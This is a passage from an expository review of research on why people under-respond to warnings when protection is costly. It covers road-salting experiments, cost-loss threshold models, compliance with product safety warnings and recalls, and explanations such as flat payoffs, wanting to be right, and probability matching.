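| 10% | 56 | 68% | 1.05 | 1.06 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 1.11 | 1.20 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 1.10 | 1.23 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 0.99 | 1.00 | $1,042 | $997 |

When the share of false alarms rose from 64 to 68 percent, compliance fell by about half a standard deviation, from 1.16 to 1.05, averaged over students who did and did not receive probabilities. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' press release *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), the researchers considered the effect moderate and saw false alarms as a "subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed warnings.

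Even this modest drop may not be due to lost trust. Lowering the computer's threshold from 20 to 10 percent added 11 recommendations, all on nights when the risk was too low for salting to be worthwhile. Frost came on only 2 of those nights. Students who could tell from the temperature that these nights were fairly mild were right to ignore the advice.

Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent removed 11 false alarms but had no significant effect on compliance, trust or costs. Adding the probability at the 20 percent threshold raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and lowered the average cost by $59 a night, almost half the possible saving. At the 40 percent threshold, the computer did not recommend salt on 11 of the 18 frosty nights. Following its advice exactly would have cost $1,138 a night, so students saved money by not complying.

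The analysis left out students who salted every night, on the assumption that they only wanted a guaranteed prize. That policy would have cost $1,000 a night, less than the average nightly cost in six of the nine groups. Leaving these students out makes students as a whole look less willing to salt than they were.

The experiment kept the cost of salt and the penalty fixed, so it can show how people respond to better or worse warnings at one cost-loss ratio, but not how the response cost affects compliance. With the computer's threshold at 20 percent, frost followed 36 percent of its recommendations to salt. A student with no other information should heed all of these recommendations when salt costs $1,000 and none when it costs $3,000. Nobody tested whether students would make that change, or whether false alarms would discourage them sooner if each one wasted $3,000.

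### When a forecaster should warn less often

LeClerc and Joslyn's higher thresholds tested the idea from Roulston and Smith that forecasters should warn less readily if false alarms reduce compliance. If all forecast probabilities are equally common and the forecaster warns above a probability $w$, warnings go out on a share $1-w$ of nights, and the average risk on those nights is $(1+w)/2$. With a compliance rate $q$, warnings save on average

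$$q\,(1-w)\left(\frac{1+w}{2}\,L-C\right)$$

per night, compared with never protecting. Raising $w$ reduces the number of warnings but makes each one worth more, because the danger behind it is more likely. With $q=w$, as in Roulston and Smith's simplest case, the best threshold is

$$w^*=\frac{2c+\sqrt{4c^2-6c+3}}{3},\qquad c=\frac{C}{L}$$

When salting costs $1,000 and the penalty is $5,000, this gives 60 percent, three times the cost-loss ratio. The table shows the results over 100 nights.

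| Warn above | Warnings | False alarms | Warnings heeded | Saved per heeded warning | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 40% | 16 | $2,000 | $32,000 |
| 60% | 40 | 20% | 24 | $3,000 | $72,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 5% | 9 | $3,750 | $33,750 |

A forecaster who warns above 20 percent issues twice as many warnings as one who warns above 60 percent, but people heed fewer of them. If people heeded every warning, the 20 percent threshold would save $160,000 and the 60 percent threshold only $120,000. Raising the threshold is therefore a way to limit the damage from poor compliance.

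This argument is strongest when protection costs little compared with the loss it prevents. If it costs half of the loss, the best threshold in the same model rises only from 50 to 67 percent, and the change lowers average costs by less than 3 percent, compared with 18 percent in the salt example. When Roulston and Smith modelled rarer dangers and people very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saved less than 5 percent, because forecast probabilities were seldom high enough to persuade such people. Britain's 60 percent threshold for severe weather probably applies to cases like this, so imperfect compliance may justify it only weakly.

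The model also assumes that compliance depends on false alarms but not on what each one costs. If $q$ equalled $w$, raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent would increase compliance by half, but LeClerc and Joslyn found no increase among students who received only advice. Their compliance score isn't the same measure as $q$, but their result doesn't support such a steep relationship. Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters give probabilities and leave the decision to the people who bear the costs. The salting experiments support this recommendation more clearly than they support higher thresholds.

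### A more expensive kind of salt

LeClerc also ran a version with a second, more expensive precaution. Special salt cost $2,000 and protected against temperatures of 0°F (−18°C) or below. Without it, such temperatures brought a $12,000 penalty, even if the student had used regular salt. On one very cold night, 286 students faced a 10, 17, 24 or 31 percent chance of such a temperature. Some saw only the temperature forecast, some also saw this probability, and others learned how much greater the odds were than on a typical winter night. The table shows how many bought special salt.

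| Chance of 0°F or below | Temperature only | With probability | With comparison to a typical night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

LeClerc set the break-even point at 2,000/12,000, again one sixth, and concluded that the comparison with a typical night made many students overcautious at 10 percent. This seems to be a mistake, because frost was practically certain that night and students needed at least regular salt. Special salt cost only $1,000 more and prevented a $12,000 penalty, which puts the break-even point at 8.3 percent. Special salt was therefore the best choice at all four probabilities, and the students who saw a probability badly under-responded. At 31 percent, regular salt cost $4,720 on average, including the expected penalty, compared with $2,000 for special salt.

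The exact percentages are uncertain because each cell had only about 24 students, who each made one decision. This version doesn't isolate the effect of the response cost, because it doubled both the cost and the penalty. LeClerc suggested keeping special salt at $2,000 and varying the penalty from $10,000 to $40,000, but didn't run that experiment. Grounds describes salting as a use of "limited resources", but only the budget was limited, and participants could borrow from the next month, so salting one night never left them without salt for another.

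### Naming a price for protection

In an experiment on climate warnings, Hembach-Stunden and colleagues measured the highest response cost people would accept. Participants stated their limits before the computer set a random price. A risk-neutral person's limit would be the possible loss of 500 points times the probability of an extreme season.

For people with accurate forecasts, the probability of frost averaged 27.5 percent without a warning and 72.5 percent with one, so the best limits averaged about 138 points without a warning and 363 with one. Participants' actual limits averaged 170 and 330 points, a rise of 160 points compared with 225 for the best limits.

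This looks like partial adjustment, but it implies the opposite mistakes from those in the cost-loss game, with participants protecting too rarely when protection is expensive and too often when it is cheap. At a price of 345 points and a risk of 72.5 percent, protection is worth buying, but the average participant's limit is too low. At a price of 150 points and a risk of 27.5 percent, it isn't worth buying, but the average participant would buy it.

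Hembach-Stunden and colleagues attribute the high limits at low risks to risk aversion, and suggest that when the risks were high, people expected less danger than the forecasts stated. The method may also have contributed, because participants had to choose a number between 0 and 500, and careless or uncertain answers on such a scale pull the average towards the middle. Students in the cost-loss game instead knew the price and decided whether to pay it. Offering people in Britain fixed prices of 100 and 400 points would show whether the reversal comes from how the experimenters asked.

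## Safety warnings that take effort to obey

Obeying most safety warnings takes effort rather than money. Someone who obeys the label on a bottle of cleaner has to find gloves and put up with wearing them. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied such warnings by making the precaution more or less inconvenient and watching what people do. Participants in these studies face what looks like a real danger, unlike the students who salted virtual roads. But nobody tells them how likely an injury is or how bad it would be, so the experimenters can't calculate the best policy.

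### Mixing disguised chemicals

Many of these experiments use a fake chemistry demonstration that Michael Wogalter and two colleagues introduced in 1985. Weaver, Gerber and colleagues (2003), in *Individual Differences in Behavioral Compliance to Warnings Representing Varying Degrees of Threat*, ran a version with 112 students who thought they were testing consumer products. The students measured and mixed five substances labelled only with letters and numbers. These were really water, flour, corn oil, sugar and corn flour, some disguised with food colouring. Rubber gloves, safety glasses and paper masks lay on the table, and an assistant watched through the open door to see how many of the three each student put on.

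One group's instructions contained no warning. The other two groups' instructions had one in the middle, headed either "NOTICE" or "WARNING". Without a warning, students who cared more about their health used 0.96 items of equipment on average, and those who cared less used 0.28. With a warning, students who liked new and risky experiences used an average of 2.00 items under "NOTICE" and 2.83 under "WARNING", but the heading made no significant difference across all students. About 97 percent of those who received a warning said they had read it, so most of the warned students who left equipment on the table had seen the instruction to use it.

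After the task, all three groups gave similar ratings of how hazardous it was and how likely an injury had been. The students gave these ratings after finishing unharmed, so they may have felt more threatened while working. But the ratings also fit a simpler explanation, that students put on the equipment because they were instructed to and it was within reach. People who comply for that reason might stop once complying takes more effort.

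McKenna tested the effect of effort on compliance with the same kind of task in *Warning compliance* (1988), an undergraduate thesis that Wogalter supervised. Participants read a warning to wear a mask and gloves, and fewer complied when doing so took more effort. Wogalter, Scott Allison and McKenna published an experiment with the same design in 1989, in which the equipment was either easy or harder to reach.

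### Doors, goggles and gloves

Researchers have found the same effect outside the laboratory. *Human Factors in Product Recall Planning* (Arndt, Ayres and colleagues, 2001) describes a study in which Wogalter's group put up a sign saying that a door was broken and could injure people. The sign had almost no effect unless another door was only a few feet away. In two studies published in 1993 by Thomas Dingus and colleagues, signs about eye injuries in racquetball increased goggle use only when goggles were available right beside the courts, and warnings on bottles of spray cleaner increased glove use only when gloves came with the bottle.

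In each case the warning worked only when it was very easy to obey. Convenience alone might not have been enough, because most of the students whom Weaver and colleagues did not warn left the equipment on the table.

The studies of goggles and gloves changed more than effort. A player who finds goggles beside the court doesn't have to own a pair, so obeying the warning also costs less money. The goggles also remind the player to wear them when they are needed. Gloves packed with a cleaner may also change what people believe about the danger, since a manufacturer is unlikely to supply gloves with a harmless product. The door study avoids this last problem, because having a second door nearby gives people no information about how dangerous the first one is.

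### Another person's example

McKenna also varied whether another person in the room obeyed the warning. One person's behaviour was enough to raise or lower participants' compliance, whether the equipment took little effort to use or a lot.

*Extending Knowledge of the Effects of Social Influence in Warning Compliance* (2000) reports three further studies. The first measured compliance at low and high cost as a baseline. In the second, a confederate (someone working for the researchers) either used the protective equipment or didn't, and compliance rose or fell accordingly. The third used a larger group of confederates who didn't all behave alike, and participants tended to follow the majority.

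It can be sensible to follow someone who knows more. Someone who walks through a supposedly broken door without trouble also shows that it works, at least once. But in the chemistry task, another student who doesn't wear the mask probably knows no more about the substances than the participant does, and any harm might take hours to appear.

The other person may also change the response cost, because wearing a mask is more embarrassing when nobody else wears one. A participant who dislikes standing out might copy the other person without learning anything about the danger. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling participants what somebody else had done and then letting them work alone. If participants copied the other person just as much in private, embarrassment couldn't be the main cause.

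### Small costs and serious injuries

People who won't walk to the next room for a mask may well be making a mistake, since the walk is trivial compared with a chemical burn, but the experiments don't prove it.

Psychologists often analyse such decisions with protection motivation theory, which Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975 to explain how frightening health messages change behaviour. In the theory's later form, people judge a threat by how severe it is and how likely they are to suffer it. They judge a precaution by whether it works, whether they can carry it out, and how burdensome it is. The theory correctly predicts that people comply less when a precaution takes more effort. But it doesn't specify how much weight each factor should have, so it provides no break-even point for measuring under-response.

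*Hazard Compensation and Incentive Systems* applies the cost-loss rule to precautions that may prevent only part of the loss, such as wearing a paper mask.

Suppose a student's time is worth 15 dollars an hour. Putting on equipment that is already on the table takes ten seconds, worth about 4 cents, and fetching it from another room takes two minutes, worth 50 cents. The table shows how likely an injury has to be before the equipment is worth using. All these figures are invented.

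| Harm that the equipment would prevent | Break-even chance, equipment on the table | Break-even chance, equipment in another room |
|---|---|---|
| A rash worth $50 to avoid | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 100 |
| A burn worth $5,000 to avoid | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Someone who uses the equipment when it is on the table but won't fetch it from another room acts as if the chance of injury lay between the two figures in a given row. For a burn, that range is 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 10,000. Students could reasonably believe the risk was that low, since a university is unlikely to let untrained volunteers mix chemicals that often burn people, and the substances were in fact harmless.

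A person who thought the chance of a burn was 1 in 1,000 would have no such excuse, because fetching the equipment would save them 5 dollars on average for 50 cents' worth of effort. To show under-response, an experimenter would therefore have to know what participants believed about the danger, or tell them the probability, as Ugarov and colleagues did with their coloured balls. The experimenter would also need to measure how much participants disliked the effort, perhaps by asking how much money they would want for fetching the equipment when there was no danger. Gloves can make measuring clumsy and masks can be uncomfortable, so the true response cost may be several times the value of the time.

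The similar results are better evidence of a mistake. A racquetball player risks an eye injury, while someone using a household cleaner probably risks sore skin. If people weighed the danger against the effort, players should have been willing to go much further for goggles than people using the cleaner were for gloves. Yet both groups responded to the warning only when the equipment was already there. This suggests that many people tolerate a small, roughly fixed amount of inconvenience whatever the danger. The evidence is limited, though, because the studies compared a few levels of convenience and didn't measure how far anyone would go. Players may also have thought an eye injury extremely unlikely.

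*Informational Regulation of Consumer Health Risks*, an article in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, used a survey of almost 400 consumers to test whether warnings about product hazards affect precautions. The precautions were consistent with the level of risk in the warning and with the economic benefits of taking care. People who adjust in this way aren't ignoring the danger, but this consistency doesn't rule out that they adjust only partially.

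### Severity and immediate losses

If people weighed inconvenience against danger, they would accept more inconvenience to avoid a more serious injury. In the table, a burn that is 100 times worse than a rash justifies the same effort at one hundredth of the probability. Arndt and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the severity described in a warning generally doesn't affect whether people obey it, although it does affect how risky laboratory participants say a product is. They also cite a study of car recalls in which owners who responded were no more likely than those who didn't to think the defect was serious.

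This resembles the results of Botzer and colleagues' production line experiment, where students who saw predictive values adjusted the alarm well to the frequency of faults but poorly to the penalties. The comparison is loose, though, because the students knew exactly how many points they would lose, whereas a label that mentions blindness doesn't necessarily change what people expect to happen to them. Arndt and colleagues warn that exaggerating the severity can make a notice less credible, so a frightening label might raise the perceived loss but lower its perceived probability.

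Losses that are likely and immediate have a much clearer effect. According to Arndt and colleagues, compliance is usually high for out-of-order signs and for believable signs about temporary dangers such as wet floors. The cost-loss rule can easily explain this. Someone who puts a coin into a broken machine will almost certainly lose it, so walking to another machine is worthwhile even if the loss is small.

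Enforcing a safety rule can create an immediate loss for people who ignore a remote danger. Arndt and colleagues report that campaigns for motorcycle helmets and seat belts had little effect until governments made them compulsory and enforced the laws. People can be fined even on journeys without an accident, which adds to the expected loss from ignoring the advice. Drivers who began to comply only then may have thought an accident too unlikely to justify the trouble, or they may have given too little weight to a loss that seemed far away, and their response to the law is consistent with both explanations.

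### Returning a recalled product

A product recall is a warning with an unusually visible response cost. The owner must find the model number, contact the manufacturer, perhaps post the product, and do without it for a while. Arndt and colleagues cite recalls that retrieved or corrected 72 percent of major appliances but only 13 percent of coffee makers and 3 percent of string trimmers. Many of the people who kept the coffee maker said they were unwilling to give up their only one. Compliance was higher when the manufacturer offered a repair at home.

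Effort and the product's value both contribute to these differences. A free repair to an expensive appliance is worth more than one to a cheap appliance, even if the danger is the same. Heiden Associates' *Recall Effectiveness Research* (2003), a review for the United States Consumer Product Safety Commission, describes an analysis of 97 recalls from the 1970s. Recall success was strongly related to the product's price and expected useful life, and recalls of products that cost less than 2 dollars were likely to fail badly. Success was not strongly related to the severity of the hazard, though the classification of severity was highly subjective.

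A later study of 80 households in Houston found that severity did matter, but the recall was hypothetical. Fifty-four of the 80 said they would take part, a far larger share than in the coffee maker recall, although saying so took none of the effort that a real recall requires.

Counting returned products can also make people look more careless than they are. The Commission surveyed consumers about hair dryers lined with asbestos, which manufacturers offered to repair if owners sent them in. Of those who found that they had such a dryer, 27 people (about 85 percent) stopped using it. Only five accepted the repair offer, while nine threw the dryer away and 13 kept it without using it. By the usual measure of a recall, 22 of the 27 failed to comply, yet all 27 had removed the danger, most with less trouble than a repair would have taken.

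More people may have remained at risk because they never checked. Only 44 percent of the owners who had heard about asbestos in hair dryers checked their own, and about one in five of those found it. If asbestos was equally common among owners who didn't check, then of every 100 who had heard, about 20 had a dryer with asbestos. About nine of them found out, and seven or eight of those stopped using it, while the other 11 remained unaware. A one-in-five chance of finding asbestos seems a good reason to spend a few minutes checking, so failing to check is more likely to have been an under-response than refusing to send a dryer away for repair. Some owners may have had a good reason not to check, such as knowing that their dryer was a newer model.

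Other people fail to respond to a recall because they never hear about it. A 1981 study contacted 850 owners of gas water heaters that might have had a faulty thermostat control, and 69 percent had checked their heaters. Among those who hadn't, more than half said they had received no notice, and only 5 percent thought the problem unimportant. Of the owners who heard about the recall through the media, 57 percent checked, compared with 74 percent of those who also received a letter. Nearly all the students in the chemistry task had read the warning, so their refusals are better evidence about response cost than a low response rate to a recall is.

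## Why people adjust only part of the way

The table compares the main experiments so far. The last column measures each error against the policy that would have paid best.

| Experiment | Response cost varied? | Probability known? | Best policy computable? | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heights, 1977 experiment (Healy and Kubovy) | No, only the base rate | Yes | Yes | A quarter of the best shift |
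| Production line (Botzer and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too many or too few alarms, depending on the condition |
| Security patrol (Kantner and colleagues) | Yes, by instructions or money | Only from feedback | With money | Too many of whichever error was costly |
| Cockpit alarms (Bliss and colleagues) | No | Known or learned | No | Unclear |
| Tracking with warnings (Getty and colleagues) | No | Known or learned | Yes | Almost none |
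| Chemical plant (Manzey and colleagues) | Only the length of a check | Yes | Yes | Mostly too many responses |
| Cost-loss game (Bolton and Katok) | Yes | By half of the students | Yes | With probabilities, too few payments at 25 and too many at 75 |
| Gremlins (Ugarov and colleagues) | No | Could be worked out | Yes | Too much protection after reassuring hints, too little when the loss was certain |
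| Road salting (LeClerc and Joslyn) | No | By some groups | Yes | Too little salt just above the break-even point |
| Seasonal forecasts (Hembach-Stunden and colleagues) | Participants named a price | Yes | Yes | Offers too high at low risks, too low at high risks |
| Disguised chemicals (McKenna) | Yes, as effort | No | No | Unclear |

Only three experiments in the table varied the cost of an error or a response and also allow a best policy to be calculated: the production line, the patrol with money and the cost-loss game. In all three, people adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, so they responded too often under some costs and too rarely under others. A good explanation has to account for both errors. It should also explain why people respond better to probabilities than to payoffs, as they did when Healy and Kubovy varied both in a 1981 version of the heights task.

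### Little to gain near the best criterion

In the worked example where protection costs 75 tokens, a person who shifts their criterion only half as far as would be best loses 0.9 tokens more per round than someone with the best criterion, out of an average cost of about 49. The two act differently only when the evidence falls between their criteria, which happens in about 15 percent of rounds. The chance of danger in those rounds averages 69 percent, so the first person pays 75 tokens to avoid an expected loss of 69. Wasting 6 tokens in 15 percent of rounds comes to 0.9 per round. Mistakes near the best criterion always cost little, because at that criterion both actions cost the same on average.

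A person who adjusts only halfway loses almost two thirds of the 1.4 tokens per round that the evidence is worth.

People would find it hard to discover this from their results. Even someone who could see what both criteria would have earned in every round would need more than 1,600 rounds before the average difference was twice its standard error. The students in Bolton and Katok's experiment played 100 rounds. According to the flat-maxima hypothesis, people stop adjusting once they are close enough to the best criterion that further changes have little effect on their earnings.

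Corey Bohil and Todd Maddox tested this hypothesis in 2001 with eight people, who judged from the position of a dot which of two overlapping categories it came from. Sensitivity was 1 in some sessions and 2.16 in others. In two conditions, a correct answer earned 3 cents for one category and 1 cent for the other. In the other two, a correct answer earned 2 cents for either category, and one category was three times as common. Wrong answers earned nothing. The best $\beta$ was 3 in all four conditions. The median of the eight people's estimated criteria in each condition is shown below.

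| Sensitivity | What was unequal | Median $\beta$ | Share of the best shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payoffs | 1.42 | 32% |
| 1 | Base rates | 2.41 | 80% |
| 2.16 | Payoffs | 2.27 | 74% |
| 2.16 | Base rates | 2.77 | 93% |

Bohil and Maddox took the improvement at higher sensitivity as support for the flat-maxima hypothesis. Near the best criterion, missing it by a given distance reduces the expected payoff about twice as much at a sensitivity of 2.16 as at 1. A model in which people stopped adjusting at the same steepness of the payoff curve at both sensitivities also fitted six of the eight people better than a model in which sensitivity made no difference.

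This support is weaker than it looks. At the higher sensitivity, the best criterion is also less than half as far from the midpoint. The two changes roughly cancel, so someone who stopped adjusting once the gain from moving further fell to a fixed level would not cover a larger share of the distance. Yet with unequal payoffs, the share rose from a third to three quarters. Flat payoffs also can't explain why people did better with unequal base rates than with unequal payoffs, since the best policy earned the same in both cases and the reward fell off equally fast around it.

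Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number is a cleaner test, because it increases the loss from a mistake without changing the best criterion. Bohil and Maddox made the payoffs six times as large in a later experiment, published in 2003. According to Garcia, Rafaï and Massoni, people then came closer to the best criterion. Flat payoffs therefore probably contribute to the shortfall, but something else has to explain why people respond differently to payoffs and base rates.

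### Wanting to be right

People may also care about giving the correct answer, even when they are paid for something else. The criterion that earns the most is also the most accurate when only the base rates are unequal, but not when the payoffs are unequal. In the experiment with the dots, earning the most meant giving up about 8 percentage points of accuracy at a sensitivity of 1, but only 3 points at 2.16. A person who wanted both money and correct answers would therefore do worst with unequal payoffs and low sensitivity, which is where the eight people did worst.

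Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues (2020), in *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments*, describe partial adjustment with separate weights for the two kinds of information. In the terms used here, a person's criterion is

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\left[a_p \ln\frac{1-p}{p} + a_v \ln\frac{V_{CR}-V_{FA}}{V_{hit}-V_{miss}}\right]$$

The best policy sets both weights to 1. A weight between 0 and 1 means partial adjustment, and most studies that compared the two weights found that people give payoffs the lower one. For example, Botzer and colleagues' students who saw predictive values had a weight above 1 for probability and about 0.35 for penalties. The formula assumes that the effects of probability and payoffs add up, which is only roughly true. When Bohil and Maddox changed base rates and payoffs together, the shift in participants' criteria differed from the sum of the separate shifts in 23 of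 48 cases.

Ordinary feedback may encourage people to want correct answers. After a mistake, a typical display shows participants that they earned nothing and could have earned 3 points, even if the best policy would have made the same mistake. Maddox and Bohil tried a display that compared participants with the best policy instead of with a perfect judge, so someone who made a mistake that the best policy also made would see that both had earned nothing.

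In the 2003 experiment, eight people diagnosed imaginary patients from the height of a bar, with each kind of feedback at each sensitivity. They came closer to the best criterion when the feedback compared them with the best policy, especially at low sensitivity, where accuracy and earnings conflict more. The improvement in points was less certain (p = 0.08). In a model fitted to the choices, the weight people gave accuracy declined with practice under this feedback but stayed about the same under ordinary feedback.

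The new display may have worked for another reason. It showed the true disease and what the best policy had earned, so people could infer the best policy's answer and copy it. They might have learned where the criterion should be without caring any less about accuracy. Showing participants the best criterion at the start would help to separate these explanations. If they still adjusted only part of the way, not knowing the criterion couldn't be the reason. LeClerc did something close to this by giving students the 17 percent threshold for salting roads, and on average they did no better than students without it.

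A desire to be accurate can also explain the errors in the cost-loss game. A student who only wanted to be right would pay for protection whenever the loss was more likely than not, whatever the price. The best threshold for paying was 25 percent at the low price and 75 percent at the high one, so a student who compromised between the best threshold and 50 percent would pay too rarely at the low price and too often at the high one. In the salting experiment, the students who named a threshold put it at 31 percent on average, between the best threshold of 17 percent and the most accurate one of 50 percent.

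A preference for being right over being paid more can't explain why people adjust too little to base rates, as Healy and Kubovy's students did when they judged heights. Those students would have been right more often, as well as better paid, if they had adjusted fully.

### Probability matching

Trying to be right as often as possible can't explain probability matching, because people who match are right less often than people who always choose the likelier answer. People who match may instead want to be right on every trial, which requires predicting the rare outcome too.

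People do this even when they have had no chance to learn from results. Rubinstein (2002) asked students in two classes to guess the colours of five cards in sealed envelopes. The students knew how common each colour was, so the best answer was to guess green, the most common colour, for every card. Only 42 percent of one class and 38 percent of the other did so, while about 30 percent guessed a mix of colours that roughly matched the actual proportions.

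Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, tested an evolutionary explanation for matching. Suppose that an action succeeds in 70 percent of seasons and the alternative succeeds in the other 30 percent. Animals that choose the right action have three offspring and the others have none. If all of the animals always choose the likelier action, the first bad season wipes them out. When a share $f$ chooses it, the population's long-run growth depends on

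$$0.7\ln(3f) + 0.3\ln\bigl(3(1-f)\bigr)$$

which is highest at $f = 0.7$, or exact matching. If the wrong action still produces one offspring and the right one produces two, it is best for all of the animals to choose the likelier action. People who inherited such habits might match when a wrong choice earns nothing, even in a game where matching loses them money.

Lo and colleagues recruited 82 people at MIT and had each guess 200 times whether a picture of Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt would appear. One picture came up 70 percent of the time, in no pattern. A correct guess earned two virtual dollars, worth 10 cents. A wrong guess earned nothing in one version and one virtual dollar in the other. The researchers excluded seven people who failed a simple attention check, and they dropped everyone else's first 50 guesses.

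People guessed the rarer picture more often when wrong guesses earned nothing, as the evolutionary model predicts (one-sided p = 0.022). The flat-maxima hypothesis predicts the opposite, because guessing the rarer picture lost an average of 0.8 virtual dollars in that version and only 0.4 in the other. But the result needs repeating, since it comes from 75 people and appeared only among those who said they had followed a strategy.

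Few people seem to have matched exactly. The median participant guessed 129 pictures correctly, compared with an expected 140 for always choosing the more common picture and 116 for matching. Someone who chose the more common picture about 86 percent of the time would average 129. Forty-four percent of participants thought they had found a pattern, and these people chose the rarer picture more often. People who had taken classes in probability or statistics also chose it more often, perhaps because they were trying to beat the game.

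The experiment shows that payoffs can affect matching, but it does not show how response cost affects it. Both kinds of wrong guess always earned the same amount, so the best policy never changed. An experiment about warnings would have to penalize one kind of mistake more than the other.

Matching also becomes less common when people get large payments, regular and meaningful feedback, and long practice. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, found that all three helped, and many people ended up choosing the better of two options every time. Manzey and colleagues' students also had money at stake, practice and exact error rates, and most of them answered nearly all of the alarms or almost none. But pay and practice don't guarantee full adjustment to unequal payoffs. In Bohil and Maddox's dot-judging experiment, people had 480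 paid trials with feedback in each condition, and most still adjusted only part of the way.

### Learning which criterion pays

In 1998, Ido Erev proposed a model in which people learn a criterion by trial and error, without knowing the base rate or calculating anything. He called it a cutoff reinforcement learning model. A cutoff is a possible position for the criterion.

The learner has a limited set of evenly spaced cutoffs and, at first, an equal tendency to use each one. Before each decision, the learner picks a cutoff at random, with a probability equal to its share of the total tendency. If the evidence is above the cutoff, the learner responds as if the danger were real. The payoff then changes the tendencies, roughly as follows:

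$$q_k \leftarrow (1-\phi)\,q_k + g_{jk}\,(v-r)$$

$q_k$ is the tendency to use cutoff $k$, and $\phi$ is how much the learner forgets each time. The payoff $v$ counts as good or bad relative to a reference point $r$, which moves with experience. The weight $g_{jk}$ spreads the effect from the chosen cutoff, $j$, to its neighbours, so a success at one cutoff also makes nearby ones more attractive. Tendencies can't fall below a small positive minimum, so the learner never rules out a cutoff completely.

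A simplified example without forgetting or spreading shows how this leads to partial adjustment. Suppose the learner receives 100 tokens each round, protection costs 75 tokens, and sensitivity is 1.

| Cutoff | Average tokens left | Chance of use, reference point 0 | Chance of use, reference point 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.10 | 34.6 | 15% | 0% |
| −0.55 | 41.2 | 18% | 4% |
| 0 | 47.1 | 21% | 24% |
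| +0.55 | 50.5 | 22% | 35% |
| +1.10 (best) | 51.4 | 23% | 38% |

The last two columns give the chance that the learner uses each cutoff after trying all five equally often. If every token counts as a reward, the average cutoff is 0.10, about a tenth of the best shift. If only tokens above 40 count, the average is 0.58, just over half. With more practice, the better cutoffs accumulate more reward and the learner uses them more often, but the two best are hard to tell apart because they differ by less than one token.

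Luck can also mislead the learner. Ignoring a faint sign of danger usually brings a good payoff even when it is a mistake, and a run of such successes reinforces a bad threshold. This could explain why some people in Lehto's 1998 study moved their warning thresholds in the wrong direction.

The model depends on people learning from results, so it can't explain the behavior of Rubinstein's students or the partial shifts on Kantner and colleagues' patrols without feedback, since neither group saw results. Those participants must have had the habit before the experiments.

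### Risk, misjudged probabilities and the default

Risk aversion makes people protect themselves more at every price, so it can't explain why students in the cost-loss game paid too rarely when protection was cheap. It also can't explain why students left virtual roads unsalted, or why some of Ugarov and colleagues' participants wouldn't pay 5 dollars to avoid a sure loss of 20 dollars.

People who dislike risk could also value larger payments less than in proportion to their size. For a $\beta$ of 1.42 to be the best choice for the people judging dots, 3 cents would have to be worth only 1.42 times as much to them as 1 cent. That is hard to believe, and the same people acted as if the ratio were 2.27 when the categories were easier to tell apart.

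Misjudged probabilities are a better explanation for some of the results. People who think that rare events are more common than they are, and common events rarer, will adjust too little to base rates. They will also offer too much for protection at low risks and too little at high risks, as Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' participants did. But misjudged probabilities don't explain the results of the cost-loss game. A student who treated a 20 percent risk as 30 percent would pay 25 tokens when it wasn't worthwhile, and one who treated an 80 percent risk as 70 percent wouldn't pay 75 tokens when it was. Students who saw the probabilities made the opposite mistakes, not paying 25 tokens when it was worthwhile and paying 75 when it wasn't.

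People could also overestimate their own ability. Someone with a sensitivity of 1 who believed it was 2 would choose a criterion half as far from the midpoint as the best one. Overconfidence would produce equal shortfalls for base rates and payoffs, so it can't explain why the shortfall for payoffs is usually larger.

Payoffs may affect how sure people are that they are right. Locke and colleagues asked people to judge which way a pattern tilted and to say whether they were confident. Confidence should depend on how probable the answer is, not on how much it pays, but nobody's judgments followed this rule. Some people ignored both base rates and payoffs, and the others needed less evidence to feel confident in an answer that paid more. When people say how likely a danger is, their answers may therefore partly reflect the payoffs.

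Attachment to the default action explains why Bolton and Katok's students resisted advice to leave it, but it doesn't explain partial adjustment. When protection costs 75 and half of all rounds are dangerous, the default is not to pay, and someone who adjusts halfway leaves it too often. Kantner and colleagues' students likewise gave up money because they wouldn't keep giving the same answer. In the cost-loss game, students who saw probabilities were also more reliable at leaving the default when they should have than at staying with it when they should have. The default seems to matter mainly to people who must rely on somebody else's advice.

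### Showing the payoffs last

People may also give payoffs too little weight because they are thinking about the evidence when they decide. In most of these experiments, participants learn the payoffs at the start and see the evidence just before they answer. Garcia, Rafaï and Massoni (2017) varied this order in *Information Order Shifts Criterion Placement in Perceptual Decisions*. Fifty-eight students at an Australian university judged which of two circles held more dots, and the payoffs changed on every trial. The students saw the payoffs before the dots in half of the blocks and after the dots in the other half.

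The best $\beta$ was always one third. The students' average $\beta$ was 0.95 when the payoffs came first and 0.86 when they came last, or about 5 and 14 percent of the best shift. The difference was statistically significant, but it closed only a small part of the gap between the students' average and the best $\beta$. Students may have judged the dots slightly less well when the payoffs came last (a sensitivity of 0.95 against 1.02), though this could be chance.

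Garcia and colleagues also varied the size of the stakes. With the smallest stakes, a correct answer was worth 3 points more than a mistake on one side and 1 point more on the other. With the largest, the differences were 30 and 10 points. Students came closer to the best criterion with the largest stakes than with the smallest, as the flat-maxima hypothesis predicts, but they were still far from it.

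The researchers think that people partly forget the first piece of information they see while they deal with the second. In this experiment the payoffs were easy to forget, because they changed every time and the students had to remember them while they looked at the dots. But the students in Botzer and colleagues' experiment could see the penalties on the screen throughout and still adjusted too little, so forgetting can explain only some of the shortfall.

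## When people doubt a danger because they dislike the remedy

The price of protection should affect whether people act on a warning, but not how likely they think the danger is. If salt becomes three times as expensive, a road manager should salt less often, but frost is no less likely. In practice, people may let the price influence their estimate of the danger. Locke and colleagues found that some people needed less evidence to feel confident in an answer that paid more. Someone who would lose a lot by heeding a warning might similarly come to believe there is no danger.

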